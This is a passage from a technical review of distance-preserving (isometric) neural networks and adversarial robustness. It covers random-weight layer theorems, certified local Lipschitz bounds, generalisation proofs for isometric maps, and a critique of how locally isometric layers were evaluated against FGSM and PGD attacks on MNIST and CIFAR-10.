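The first theorem of Giryes and colleagues covers a single layer and uses only the signs of its units' outputs. The weights of each unit define a plane through the origin, and the sign of the unit's output shows which side of the plane an input is on. A random plane separates two inputs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. With many units, the share whose signs differ is therefore close to θ/π, so counting them gives the approximate angle. Giryes and colleagues show that this map is, with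 high probability, a delta-isometry from angles to counts of differing signs. For a layer of m units, delta is at most C·m^(−1/6)·ω^(1/3), so halving the bound takes 64 times as many units. Here C is a constant and ω measures how widely the data spread across different directions.

Another theorem covers ordinary Euclidean distances after a ReLU, the operation that sets negative outputs to zero. The original version had a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019) found and corrected in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*. For two inputs x and y at an angle θ, the expected squared distance after one layer is

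½·‖x − y‖² − ‖x‖·‖y‖·(sin θ − θ·cos θ)/π.

The original paper had a plus sign instead of the first minus sign after ‖x − y‖². With the corrected formula, a layer multiplies the distance between two inputs of equal length by about 0.71 if they are nearly parallel, 0.58 if they are at right angles, and 0.5 if they point in opposite directions. Squared distances shrink to between a quarter and a half of their original size, with an error of up to delta.

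The sign matters for classification. Giryes and colleagues claimed that a random layer shrinks distances most between inputs at a small angle, which usually belong to the same class, so even an untrained network would help separate the classes. Gulcu and Güngör point out that the corrected formula implies the opposite, because distances shrink most between inputs at a large angle. In *Correction*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2020) agreed that the formula was wrong but maintained that the error affected only one claim in their paper. The result that a random layer roughly preserves distances, up to an overall scale, still holds.

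This kind of distance preservation covers distances between natural images but in practice not those between an image and its altered copies, and random networks do have adversarial examples. Because delta is an absolute tolerance, the theorem gives no useful lower bound for pairs that are very close together. It also needs at least C·ω⁴/δ⁴ units, which is reasonable only if the data spread in few directions. A full ball of radius r in n dimensions has ω of about 2r√n, and the lower bound on distances is trivial unless delta is below r². The theorem would therefore require more than 16·C·n²/r⁴ units, or about 10^16 times C for CIFAR-10 images scaled to length 1 or less and a ball of radius 0.01.

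Giryes and colleagues also tested a related theorem about angles on a trained 19-layer ImageNet network. Gulcu and Güngör accept this theorem as correct. According to the theory, each layer should reduce small angles by about 5%, leaving 66% of the original angle after eight layers and 44% after sixteen. Across 30,000 sampled pairs of inputs, the measured ratios clustered close to these values, and pairs that started at much larger angles generally stayed at larger angles.

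This is consistent with the near-zero Mantel scores of similar networks, although the two seem to conflict. Different photographs are at widely varying angles to one another, so a network can distort those angles moderately without changing their order, but the noisy copies in the Mantel experiment had almost no order to preserve.

### Certified stretch compared with attack success

Random sampling can miss the worst direction in a ball, so a reliable measure of stretching has to cover every direction. The exact local Lipschitz constant takes too much computation to find for large networks, so Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute an upper bound that provably holds throughout a given ball. Their method works layer by layer. It bounds the values each unit can receive from inputs in the ball, then uses that range to work out how steeply the unit's output can change. It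 combines these slopes into a Lipschitz bound for the layers so far.

The new bound can be very tight when the ball is small. For a randomly generated network of 30 layers, multiplying the layers' stretch limits gives a bound of about 3 × 10^10. As the radius shrank, the new bound fell almost to 0.0015, the largest stretch factor at the centre of the ball. The true constant can't be lower than that.

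Xu and Sivaranjani then compared two small networks trained on MNIST digits, one with ordinary training and the other with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. Both had at least 98% accuracy. They computed bounds around 20 randomly sampled points at eight l2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, and ran a PGD attack on the test set at the same radii. At every radius, the network with the penalty had a lower average bound and a lower rate of successful attacks.

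This is better evidence than the ratios from random noise, because the bound covers the whole ball and the attack searches for the worst change. But it comes from only two networks, and the penalty acts directly on the quantity being compared. A smaller bound could also reflect smaller scores overall, a problem that margin certificates avoid. For the penalised network, the local bounds gave certified radii that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from multiplying the layers' limits. These results support limiting how much a network stretches distances. The method sets no lower limit on distances, so it can't show whether the robust network was closer to an isometry.

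### How far attacks move the features

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how attacks rearrange a network's features. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three had ordinary training, and the other 45 each trained on one of three one-step attacks at one of five strengths. For each network, they took the last hidden layer's features for 1,000 test images and compared them before and after an attack.

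One measure, normalised displacement, is the average distance that an attack moves an image's features, divided by the median distance between the features of two unchanged images. Rescaling the features does not change this ratio. A second measure, neighbour recovery, is the share of attacked images whose unchanged original is still among the ten nearest unchanged images. For their main results, Ismalej and colleagues computed both measures after compressing the features to three dimensions. The compression adds a link between each image and its attacked copy, so both measures reflect these links as well as the feature distances.

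Their main finding is that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite orders. The networks trained on what the paper calls the l-infinity attack lost the least accuracy when tested against the attack they were trained on. Yet across all three attacks, their features moved the most of any adversarially trained networks. At the highest strength, their average displacement was 0.233 and their neighbour recovery was only 30%.

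The difficulty of the attacks explains much of this disagreement, as Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike FGSM, their l-infinity attack changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full allowed amount and the others by less. At the highest strength, the average l2 length of the change was 2.63 for FGSM and 0.64 for the l-infinity attack. When the networks face the same FGSM attack, the two measures agree on the order:

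| Training, at the highest strength | Accuracy under FGSM | Normalised displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.414 |
| On the l-infinity attack | 19.2% | 0.300 |
| On FGSM | 53.3% | 0.206 |

In all 45 combinations of attack, strength and defence, the features of the adversarially trained networks moved no farther than those of the ordinary networks. This fits the view that robust networks stretch distances less in the directions attackers use. But the study used only one-step attacks, which can fail because of gradient masking, so the accuracies may be too high. The networks were also small and were trained on few images.

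Attacks on the ordinary networks lowered accuracy with little distortion of the uncompressed features. At the second-lowest strength, about four brightness levels, FGSM changes averaged 0.33 in length in pixel space and moved the features by 2.26 on average, nearly seven times as far. That shift was still only 7% of the median distance between two unchanged images, and every attacked image still had its original among its ten nearest neighbours. Yet accuracy fell from 89.3% to 80.6%, presumably because some images lay close to a decision boundary.

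## A 2015 theorem: local isometry as a condition for robust learning

Distance preservation can also be a goal of training. In *Geometry-aware Deep Transform*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2015) penalised a network for changing the angles between inputs of the same class. They also proved that a map close to an isometry in small regions leads to what they called robust learning. They focused on small training sets, not adversarial attacks, and especially on face recognition, where the public collections held only a few photographs of each person.

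### Keeping part of the original similarity

The Geometry-aware Deep Transform, or GDT, works with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For every pair of training inputs, the objective sets a target for the cosine similarity of their features and penalises the squared difference from that target. The target is −1 if the inputs belong to different classes. If they share a class, it is

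λ + (1 − λ) × (cosine similarity of the two inputs),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the objective pulls every class into a single direction, as metric learning usually does: it trains a distance measure under which members of a class are close together. At λ = 0, it asks the network to keep the original angles within each class. For two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.6, λ = 0.4 gives a target of 0.76. Since cosine similarity ignores the lengths of vectors, GDT preserves only angles.

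Huang and his co-authors first tried this on artificial data in 100 dimensions, with two classes that no flat boundary could separate. They trained a two-layer network on 40 points per class and tested it on 1,000 per class. With λ = 1, the network separated the training points cleanly, but the two classes of test points overlapped. With λ = 0, each class stayed spread out, and the test points behaved much like the training points. The result for λ = 0.4 fell between these two. In further runs with 40 to 100 training points per class, the gap between training and test loss shrank as λ approached 0. Accuracy also rose, mostly when there were few training points.

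On MNIST digits, with 50 training images per class, preserving more of the original angles again narrowed the gap but raised the training loss. Accuracy peaked around λ = 0.5.

### Penalising changed distances directly

A companion paper, *Discriminative Robust Transformation Learning* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2015), replaced angles with ordinary distances. It combined two losses, again with a weight λ. One penalises same-class pairs that are too far apart and different-class pairs that are too close. The other penalises the absolute change that the transform makes to the distance between each training input and its nearest neighbours of the same class. A later defence against adversarial examples uses a similar within-class distance loss.

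Their artificial data this time were two noisy half-moons, which they embedded in 100 dimensions and mapped back to two with a linear transform.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.94 |
| Gap between test and training loss | 10.59 | 9.51 | 8.80 |
| Test accuracy | 92.20% | 98.30% | 91.55% |

Test loss, the sum of the first two rows, was lowest at λ = 0.25, where accuracy was worst. Accuracy there was even below the 93.35% that the same nearest-neighbour classifier reached on the untransformed data. A smaller gap in loss therefore doesn't guarantee a better classifier, and the theorem concerns only the gap.

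On MNIST, the distance penalty helped most when training images were scarce:

| Training images per class | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a standard digit network | 87.51% | 89.89% | 91.24% | 92.75% |
| Deep metric learning | 92.32% | 94.45% | 95.67% | 96.19% |
| With the distance penalty | 94.14% | 95.20% | 96.05% | 96.21% |

The lead over deep metric learning shrank from 1.8 percentage points to almost nothing at 100 images per class, compared with about 6,000 per class in the full MNIST training set. The paper's text says that lowering λ on MNIST reduced the training loss and widened the gap. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts and of what the GDT paper reports on the same digits, but it may be a wording error.

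Both papers also tested face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The training set was a public collection of 2,995 people with about 20 photographs each, and the test set was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard benchmark. All the networks had the same two layers and the same input, a hand-designed description of each face's texture in 5,000 numbers. Two photographs counted as a match if and only if the cosine similarity of the faces' features passed a threshold.

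| Accuracy on LFW | GDT paper | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original features, no network | 74.73% | 74.73% |
| DeepFace's classification loss | 88.72% | 88.72% |
| Deep metric learning | 90.20% | 90.28% |
| With angle or distance preservation | 91.72% | 92.33% |

Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.9 in both papers, so the best networks put only a tenth of the weight on preservation. In the companion paper's plot, accuracy varies by only about one percentage point between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1. The lead over deep metric learning is about two points, so some of it probably comes from other differences between the losses. The comparison covered only training losses, and Huang and colleagues cite an earlier complete system that reached 95.17% from the same kind of texture features by using a more advanced comparison rule. One NIPS reviewer of *Discriminative Robust Transformation Learning* found the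 theoretical justification strong but the experimental validation limited.

### Cells and covering numbers

The theorem uses a definition from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if there is a way to divide all possible labelled inputs into K cells, fixed before training, such that a training example and any other example in the same cell always have losses within ε of each other. If the n training examples are independent and the loss is never above M, then with probability at least 1 − p,

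|test loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M·√((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/p))/n).

The first term accounts for differences in loss within a cell. The second accounts for sampling error, since the share of training examples that fall into a cell can differ from the cell's true probability. The total mismatch can be larger when there are more cells.

Metric learning has a loss for each pair of inputs, so it needs a slightly different definition of robustness. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (Bellet and Habrard, 2012) supplies one. If a training pair has one input in cell p and the other in cell q, any other pair with one input in each of those cells must have a loss within ε of the training pair's. The bound keeps its form, but the second term doubles because both inputs in a pair contribute a sampling mismatch.

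Huang and colleagues construct the cells using a covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together cover a set. Let N be the covering number of the input space for balls of radius γ/2. They remove the overlaps between balls and split each piece by class label, which gives L·N cells, where L is the number of classes. Any two examples in a cell share a label and are at most γ apart, because they lie in the same ball.

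### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 applies to algorithms that minimise a loss on pairs, where the loss depends only on the distance between the two features and on whether the labels match. If this loss is Lipschitz in the distance with constant A, and the learned map is a δ-isometry on each cell, then the algorithm is (L·N, 2A(γ + δ))-robust.

The proof compares a training pair (x, y) with a test pair (x′, y′), where x′ lies in the same cell as x and y′ lies in the same cell as y. The two cells may be different.

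1. Two points in a cell are at most γ apart, so x′ is within γ of x, and y′ is within γ of y.
2. The map changes no distance in a cell by more than δ. The features of x and x′ are therefore at most γ + δ apart, and so are those of y and y′.
3. Replacing x with x′ changes the feature distance to y by at most γ + δ, by the triangle inequality. Replacing y with y′ changes it by at most γ + δ again. The feature distances of the two pairs therefore differ by at most 2(γ + δ).
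4. Since each cell has a single label, either both pairs match in label or neither does, and the same loss formula applies to both. Their losses differ by at most A times the difference in distance, which gives ε = 2A(γ + δ).

With A = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ε is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. If the features of a training pair are 1 apart, those of any test pair from the same cells are between 0.7 and 1.3 apart.

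The third step is a problem for GDT itself because cosine distance, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity, does not obey the triangle inequality. Two vectors at right angles are at distance 1, but a vector halfway between them is only 0.29 from each, and those two distances add up to less than 1. The angle itself does obey the inequality, as does the Euclidean distance used in the companion paper.

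The theorem requires the distances between all points in a cell to be preserved, including unsampled points, but both training methods penalise distortion only between pairs of training inputs. Neither paper reports a measurement of δ on unseen inputs.

### Robustness to new samples

In this theory, "robust" means that the loss on new data stays close to the loss on the training data. An example from Xu and Mannor shows that this is very different from resistance to attack. Their classifier divides the input space into K cells and gives every input in a cell the label that most of the cell's training examples have. With two classes, it is (2K, 0)-robust, with the lowest possible ε, because inputs in the same cell always get the same label. But suppose the inputs are single numbers, the cells are 0.1 wide, and a training input at 0.199 is in a "cat" cell that ends at 0.2, where a "lorry" cell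 begins. Increasing the input by 0.002 changes its label to "lorry", even if a person would still call it a cat.

A classifier that no attack can fool near its training inputs does have a guarantee on new data, although a classifier with that guarantee may still be easy to attack. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) adapts a result of Xu and Mannor for classifiers that are correct everywhere within distance γ of each training input. Such a classifier is (L·N, 0)-robust, where N is again the covering number at γ/2, and the guarantee follows from this robustness.

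Xu and Mannor also prove that, as the amount of training data grows without limit, an algorithm generalises if and only if it meets a looser version of their condition, which they call weak robustness. A network can perform well on new photographs and still be fragile, as Szegedy and colleagues had already shown with the networks they attacked. Even so, *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) lists adversarial examples among the many subjects where researchers have applied Xu and Mannor's bound.

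A δ-isometry gives some protection against an attack that stays within one cell, because a change of length r moves the features by at most r + δ. But with δ = 0.05, a change of length 0.01 could still move them by 0.06, six times as far. The theorem also does not guarantee that the features stay away from the decision boundary.

### When the bound becomes empty

Even as a guarantee about new data, the theorem is useful only if the number of cells is small compared with the number of training examples. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that a bound of 1 or more is empty. Take 60,000 training images in ten classes, as in MNIST, with A = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, and suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. A ball of radius 0.05 has only 1/20^k of that volume, so covering the inputs takes at least 20^k small balls. Leaving out the small term for the failure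 probability p, the bound for pairs gives:

| Dimensions | Cells, at least | ε | Sampling term, at least | Total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 0.3 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

The bound is already uninformative in three dimensions. Making the cells larger would mean fewer cells but a larger ε, and no choice of γ brings the total below about 1.2. In ten dimensions, with γ at 0.1, reducing the sampling term alone to 1 would take more than 500 trillion training images.

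Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they do not fill a ball in pixel space. For data on a smooth k-dimensional surface, Sokolić and colleagues give a covering number of at most (C/ρ)^k for balls of radius ρ, where C depends on the surface. Here k is the number of ways in which the data vary. Even for handwritten digits, k is at least four, because they vary in position, size, slant and stroke thickness.

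GDT treats each class as a single cell, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the number of cells, K, is just the number of classes. But γ is then the largest distance between any two members of a class. If two images of the same digit are 0.5 apart, ε is at least 1 and the bound again guarantees nothing. The companion paper instead uses small neighbourhoods within each class, which makes the number of cells large again.

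Bellet and Habrard concede that such bounds are loose and that the covering numbers can be large. They consider the bounds useful for showing that a method's training loss approaches its test loss as data accumulate, but not for estimating the difference between the two. According to *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), later work has improved the sampling term considerably but left the role of ε unchanged.

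### The unused half of the isometry condition

The proof uses only the limit on lengthening distances, in its second step, and never the limit on shortening them. Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, pointed this out. A map that shrinks distances satisfies the proof just as well, and its ε is smaller:

| Map on each cell, with A = 1 and γ = 0.1 | ε |
|---|---|
| Delta-isometry with δ = 0.05 | 0.3 |
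| Never lengthens a distance | 0.2 |
| Halves every distance | 0.1 |
| Sends the whole cell to one point | 0 |

The theorem therefore supports only a limit on how much distances can stretch. A limit on how much they can shrink needs a separate justification, such as the need to detect changes that alter the correct label.

Xu and Mannor had already shown that an upper limit on how fast the loss changes is enough for robustness. If the loss has Lipschitz constant c over the whole space of examples, the algorithm is (N, c·γ)-robust, where N is the covering number of that space at radius γ/2. Sokolić and colleagues later derived a guarantee for deep networks that requires only a limit on the largest singular value of the Jacobian near the training inputs.

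This makes it hard to explain the experiments with the theorem. Huang and colleagues attribute GDT's smaller gap to a smaller δ. But at λ = 1 the objective favors shrinking each class to a single direction, and a network that did so for every possible input would have an ε close to zero. The λ = 1 network had the largest gap because it shrank the classes only at the training points, while new points from the same class landed far away. Preserving some of the original distances may have helped by keeping the network from stretching the space between training points. If so, a direct limit on stretching might have worked as well, but neither paper tested one.

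Jia and colleagues went on to prove a generalisation bound that counts both the lengthening and the shortening of distances. The part of the bound that depends on the degree of isometry is lowest when all the singular values of each weight matrix are equal. But an upper bound that grows when a network shrinks distances doesn't prove that shrinking widens the generalisation gap, and by the one-sided argument it need not. Their robustness experiments used common image corruptions, which, like random noise, are not chosen to follow the directions that a network stretches most.

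## Training a network to keep within-class distances: locally isometric layers

Huang and colleagues used a penalty to preserve angles and distances within each class, to help networks learn from few examples. Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022) used a similar penalty as a defence against adversarial attacks in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*. They published a revised version under the same title in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The penalty can preserve distances between training points, but the attacks in both versions are too weak to show that it makes a network robust.

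They call a layer trained with this penalty a locally isometric layer, or LIL, but acknowledge that "within class isometry" may be a better name. "Locally" here means within a class, not within a small ball around an image, and a class can consist of several separate regions.

### How classifiers change the shape of their data

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability, and doesn't depend on the distances between inputs. Beshkov and colleagues argue that a network trained only on this loss breaks up the structure of the data and is unlikely to withstand small changes to its input. They also cite recordings of brain activity, which suggest that neural responses vary smoothly with what an animal sees, so a tiny change in the image doesn't cause a drastic change in the response.

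For artificial networks, they rely on *Topology of deep neural networks*, in which Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) tracked the shape of a class from layer to layer using Betti numbers. These numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. Bending or stretching a shape doesn't change the counts, but tearing it or gluing parts together can. The artificial data consisted of nine discs set into the holes of a larger disc, nine pairs of linked rings, and nine sets of nested spheres. The networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points.

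The Betti numbers of each class fell through the layers, usually to those of a single piece with no holes. They fell fastest in ReLU networks and more slowly in networks using tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. The loops of the linked rings lasted longest. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, notes that narrow layers appeared to simplify the data faster than wide ones.

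Naitzat and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST when they trained networks to tell zeros from the other digits. They used three scales, each setting how close two images must be to count as connected. At the finest scale, the Betti numbers of the zeros added up to 525 in the input. The total fell to 1 after six layers of a ReLU network but was still 9 after ten layers of a tanh network. The total depends heavily on the scale, and at the coarsest it was already 1 before the first layer.

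Because this method links nearby points, a change in distances can look like a change in topology. Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, avoided this by finding inputs that a ReLU network maps to exactly the same output. On smaller samples of the three artificial data sets, the Betti numbers again fell rapidly when measured with the older method, but much more gradually with the exact method. The early layers seem to squeeze and twist a class until it looks simpler, without yet merging its different points. However, the exact method only checks the linear pieces of the network that contain a data point, so it can miss some of the merging, which would make the change look slower than it is.

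We can't conclude much about robustness from either result, because topology doesn't measure how far a network stretches distances. Wang, Gao and Qi's framework had the same weakness. A change in topology also doesn't have to be harmful. A network that sent every possible image of a cat to one point and every image of a lorry to another would destroy all the structure within each class, yet no small change to a cat image could make the network mistake it for a lorry. Beshkov notes that cross-entropy training tends towards something similar, called neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around their average. But a network can do this for its training images without doing it for slightly altered copies of them.

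### The distance penalty

The training loss for a batch of N images is

cross-entropy + β · (1/N²) · Σ (input distance − feature distance)².

The sum covers every pair of images that share a class, counted in both orders. All distances are Euclidean, and the features come from the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger β gives more weight to preserving distances. If the sum included pairs from different classes, the penalty would push the network towards a global isometry.

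Suppose a batch contains two cats, A and B, and a lorry, C. A and B are 5 apart in the input, and C is only 2 from A. The network places the features of A and B 3 apart and those of C 10 from both. The squared difference for the cats is (5 − 3)² = 4. This is counted twice and divided by 3² = 9, because the batch has three images, which gives a penalty of about 0.89. With β = 0.1, this adds 0.089 to the loss. Placing the cats 7 apart would give the same penalty, because stretching and shrinking are treated alike. Moving the lorry from 2 to 10 away from A adds no penalty, so the network can separate the classes freely.

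Batch size matters because the penalty is computed over pairs of images from the same class. A batch of one image has no pairs, so the penalty disappears. Each MNIST training batch had 100 images, roughly ten of each digit, so about 900 of the 9,900 ordered pairs counted towards the penalty.

### Linked rings and a torus

In three dimensions, two linked rings can't be separated without breaking one of them. In four dimensions, one ring can move past the other. Beshkov and colleagues trained networks with four layers of 20 tanh units to tell two such rings apart. A network trained with the distance penalty separated the rings while preserving the distances within each ring almost perfectly. When trained with cross-entropy alone, a network placed most points of the same ring very close together.

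This experiment shows that a classifier doesn't have to distort its classes to separate them, even when they are entangled. The authors say the mathematics predicts this, since wide layers provide the extra dimensions. The preprint contrasts the result with Naitzat and colleagues' argument that networks must change topology to untangle such data, while the journal version says the result complements their argument. But the rings are unusually easy to preserve, because each is a one-dimensional curve and the network has 20 units per layer, whereas on MNIST the network has to fit 784-pixel images into layers of 100 units.

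The second experiment stacked several LILs to classify data at different levels of detail. The first LIL separates the coarse classes while preserving distances within them. The next takes the resulting features and divides them into finer classes, or joins some of them again. Each LIL has its own classification layer, and training signals pass back only as far as the preceding LIL. The data were 1,600 slightly noisy points on a torus, the surface of a ring, divided into cylindrical sections. The stacked network classified more than 99% of the points correctly at each level. β was 10 in the journal version and 100 in the preprint.

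The journal version also maps the length of the gradient at each point of the torus. The gradient is longest near the cuts between sections, and the authors conclude that the learned map is isometric everywhere except around decision boundaries. Steep regions are unavoidable here because neighbouring sections touch. If two points are 0.01 apart on opposite sides of a cut and their features are 1 apart, the network has stretched that distance a hundredfold. But the gradient's length doesn't show whether the map is isometric elsewhere, because a short gradient is equally compatible with a map that shrinks distances.

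On the torus, a steep region at a cut does no harm, because the correct label changes there. Classes of images usually have gaps between them, and the network has to become steep somewhere in the gap to push the classes apart quickly. The penalty doesn't determine where, so the steep region could lie halfway between the classes or so close to a training image that a small change to the image would cross it.

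### What the penalty leaves free inside a ball

Beshkov and colleagues expect locally isometric layers to make a network more robust because an isometry has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which limits its derivatives. By the chain rule, this also limits the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They conclude that attacks that rely on this gradient, such as FGSM and PGD, will be weaker.

This reasoning requires the network to preserve distances throughout a region around the image. The derivative at a point depends on inputs arbitrarily close to it, but the penalty only compares training images, which are much farther apart. Two handwritten digits that differ completely at 50 pixels and match elsewhere have a Euclidean distance of √50, or about 7.1, and an l-infinity distance of 1. An attacker who may change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.01 can move the image by at most 0.28 in Euclidean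 distance. The network could preserve every distance between training images and still have outputs that change very steeply at this smaller scale, so the penalty doesn't bound the Jacobian inside the ball.

Adding slightly altered copies of each image to the training set would only partly close this gap, because the penalty measures the absolute change in a distance. Stretching a distance of 0.1 tenfold, to 1, gives a squared error of 0.81, while stretching a distance of 5 by a fifth, to 6, gives a squared error of 1. The tenfold stretch is penalized less, even though it matters far more to an attacker. A penalty on the ratio of the new distance to the original would not have this problem.

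The training images also don't test every direction in which an attacker can change an image. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are blank in every training example. If blank pixels have the value 0, neither part of the loss changes the first-layer weights attached to them, so these weights keep their random starting values.

The penalty also could not produce a true isometry in a ball of MNIST images, because the last hidden layer has only 100 units, while the images have 784 pixels. At best, the network could approximate a partial isometry that preserves distances along the directions in which digits of the same class vary.

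Even a proper bound on the gradient would not weaken FGSM in the way the argument suggests. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes the same step if every component is a hundred times smaller. A small gradient helps only if it stays small across the whole perturbation ball, which keeps the loss from rising much anywhere in it. If the gradient is small only at the image itself, the result may just be gradient masking.

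The paper also cautions that the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is hard to estimate and might even be smaller than that of a LIL almost everywhere except at a few breaking points, in which case something else would have to explain the improvement. The rings experiment gives this possibility some support. Ordinary training pulled points of the same class together, and the distance penalty pushed them apart again, which a limit on stretching alone gives no reason to do.

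The argument is weaker still for the CIFAR-10 networks. Beshkov and colleagues removed the last layer of an already trained convolutional network, VGG13, attached a LIL with three layers of 1,000 units, and trained only the LIL. If the penalty compares the LIL's features with the VGG features it receives, it doesn't measure how much the VGG network has already stretched the distances between images. A pixel change that the frozen VGG layers magnify fifty times would stay magnified even if the LIL were a perfect isometry.

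### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Beshkov and colleagues trained networks with six values of β. The table gives their accuracy on unchanged test images.

| β | MNIST, preprint | MNIST, journal version | CIFAR-10, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.01% | 96.64% | 84.79% |
| 0.001 | 96.88% | 97.14% | 85.93% |
| 0.01 | 96.86% | 96.79% | 86.75% |
| 0.1 | 96.65% | 97.01% | 85.45% |
| 1 | 95.88% | 96.93% | 79.28% |
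| 10 | 88.16% | 95.17% | 25.42% |

On MNIST, small values of β make little difference to accuracy. In the journal version, accuracy is half a percentage point higher at β = 0.001 than at β = 0, but in the preprint it is slightly lower. The small gain could easily be chance, because the results for ordinary training differ by 0.37 points between the two versions, even though both describe the same training set-up. The seven-point gap at β = 10 is too large to dismiss as chance, and neither version explains it.

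The gain on CIFAR-10 is larger, about two points for β = 0.01, but accuracy falls sharply as β increases further. At β = 10, the network gets only 25.42% of the images right, compared with 10% for guessing. Its robust accuracy can't exceed 25.42% at any radius, even if attacks barely lower its accuracy. Beshkov and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between performance and robustness.

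### What the attack curves can show

Both versions test the MNIST networks with FGSM, using l-infinity steps between 0.01 and 1, and the journal version adds the same test on CIFAR-10. In all the plots of these tests, the authors report a "stark improvement" in accuracy under attack as β increases. The preprint reports a similar improvement on MNIST against PGD with ten steps and a radius of 0.5. The journal version leaves out the PGD results, so its only evidence of robustness comes from FGSM, a one-step attack. It also says that the MNIST results are not competitive with the state of the art, but doesn't show the data for this comparison.

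The PGD test is hard to interpret because its radius is so large. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker set every pixel to 0.5, which turns any image into the same grey square. The network gives that square a single label, which is correct for the images of one digit at most. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the MNIST test set, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above about 11% at this radius. If a curve is higher than that, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

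The same limit applies to FGSM at steps of 0.5 or more. At these sizes, FGSM is less effective against a network that keeps 60% accuracy than against one that keeps 20%, but the first network isn't more robust.

The PGD plot is also hard to interpret because its horizontal axis shows the size of each step, not the radius. The step sizes cover the same range as in the FGSM test. With ten steps, the attack can reach the edge of the ball of radius 0.5 only if each step is at least 0.05. Steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.1 in total, so the left end of the plot tests a much smaller radius. An improvement there could be genuine, but ten small steps are a weak attack, and accuracy under such an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

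An attacker can also choose the step size that works best for each image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore recommends counting an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack tried. The PGD plot shows a separate accuracy for each step size, which makes a network look more robust than the recommended measure would.

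The attacks may also have targeted the wrong loss. In both versions, the mathematical argument describes an FGSM attack on the whole training loss, including the distance penalty. If the experiments used the same loss, each attack was aimed partly at distorting distances instead of changing the network's answer, and increasingly so as β grew. The attack would then get weaker as β increased, even if the networks were no more robust. *Imbalanced Gradients* reports failures of this kind in other defences. An attack on the cross-entropy alone would rule this out.

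### Tests that would settle the matter

A good next test would be PGD with many more steps and several random starts, at a range of radii well below 0.5. A radius of 0.3 is common on MNIST, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports results for other defences at that radius. AutoAttack, from the same paper, was available two years before the preprint on LILs.

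AutoAttack would be particularly useful here because one of its four parts, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It makes random changes to an image and chooses which to keep using only the network's outputs. *Square Attack* (2019) tested it on a defence that averages a network's answers over points around the input. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to eight brightness levels, that defence appeared to have 88.4% robust accuracy under PGD, but Square Attack reduced this to 15.8%. On ImageNet, the figure fell from 76.1% to 0.4%.

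Some defences lose less than this under a better attack. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of one ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%. Testing LILs with FGSM can't show whether a better attack would lower their accuracy by a lot or a little.

Some of the guide's other checks would take little compute on networks this small. One is to try at least 10,000 random changes to each image and confirm that they succeed less often than the gradient attack. Another is to look for a provable lower bound on robustness. The MNIST networks have only four layers of 100 units, so a bound on the Lipschitz constant inside each ball, like the one Xu and Sivaranjani compute, could test the paper's explanation directly. If a higher β doesn't reduce the stretching relative to the margin, the penalty isn't working as proposed.

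Even a test with a strong attack would not show whether preserving distances is what improves robustness. Testing that requires comparing the distance penalty with one that penalises only pairs whose distance has grown. If both make networks equally robust at the same ordinary accuracy, the benefit comes from limiting the stretching. If the two-sided penalty does better, that would be evidence for isometry. Neither version of the paper includes this comparison, a test with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack, or a certified bound. The code is public, so others could run these tests, but it isn't clear whether anyone has.

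## Constraining the Jacobian around each input: partial isometry, 2024

A penalty on the distances between training images doesn't limit how steeply a network changes between them. *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024) penalised the Jacobian at each training image to control how the network responds to very small steps in every direction. A network with fewer outputs than inputs can't be a full isometry, so the paper aimed for a partial one, in which the network stretches all the directions that affect its prediction by the same factor and may ignore the rest. It also measured changes in the prediction with a distance from statistics.

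### A distance between predictions
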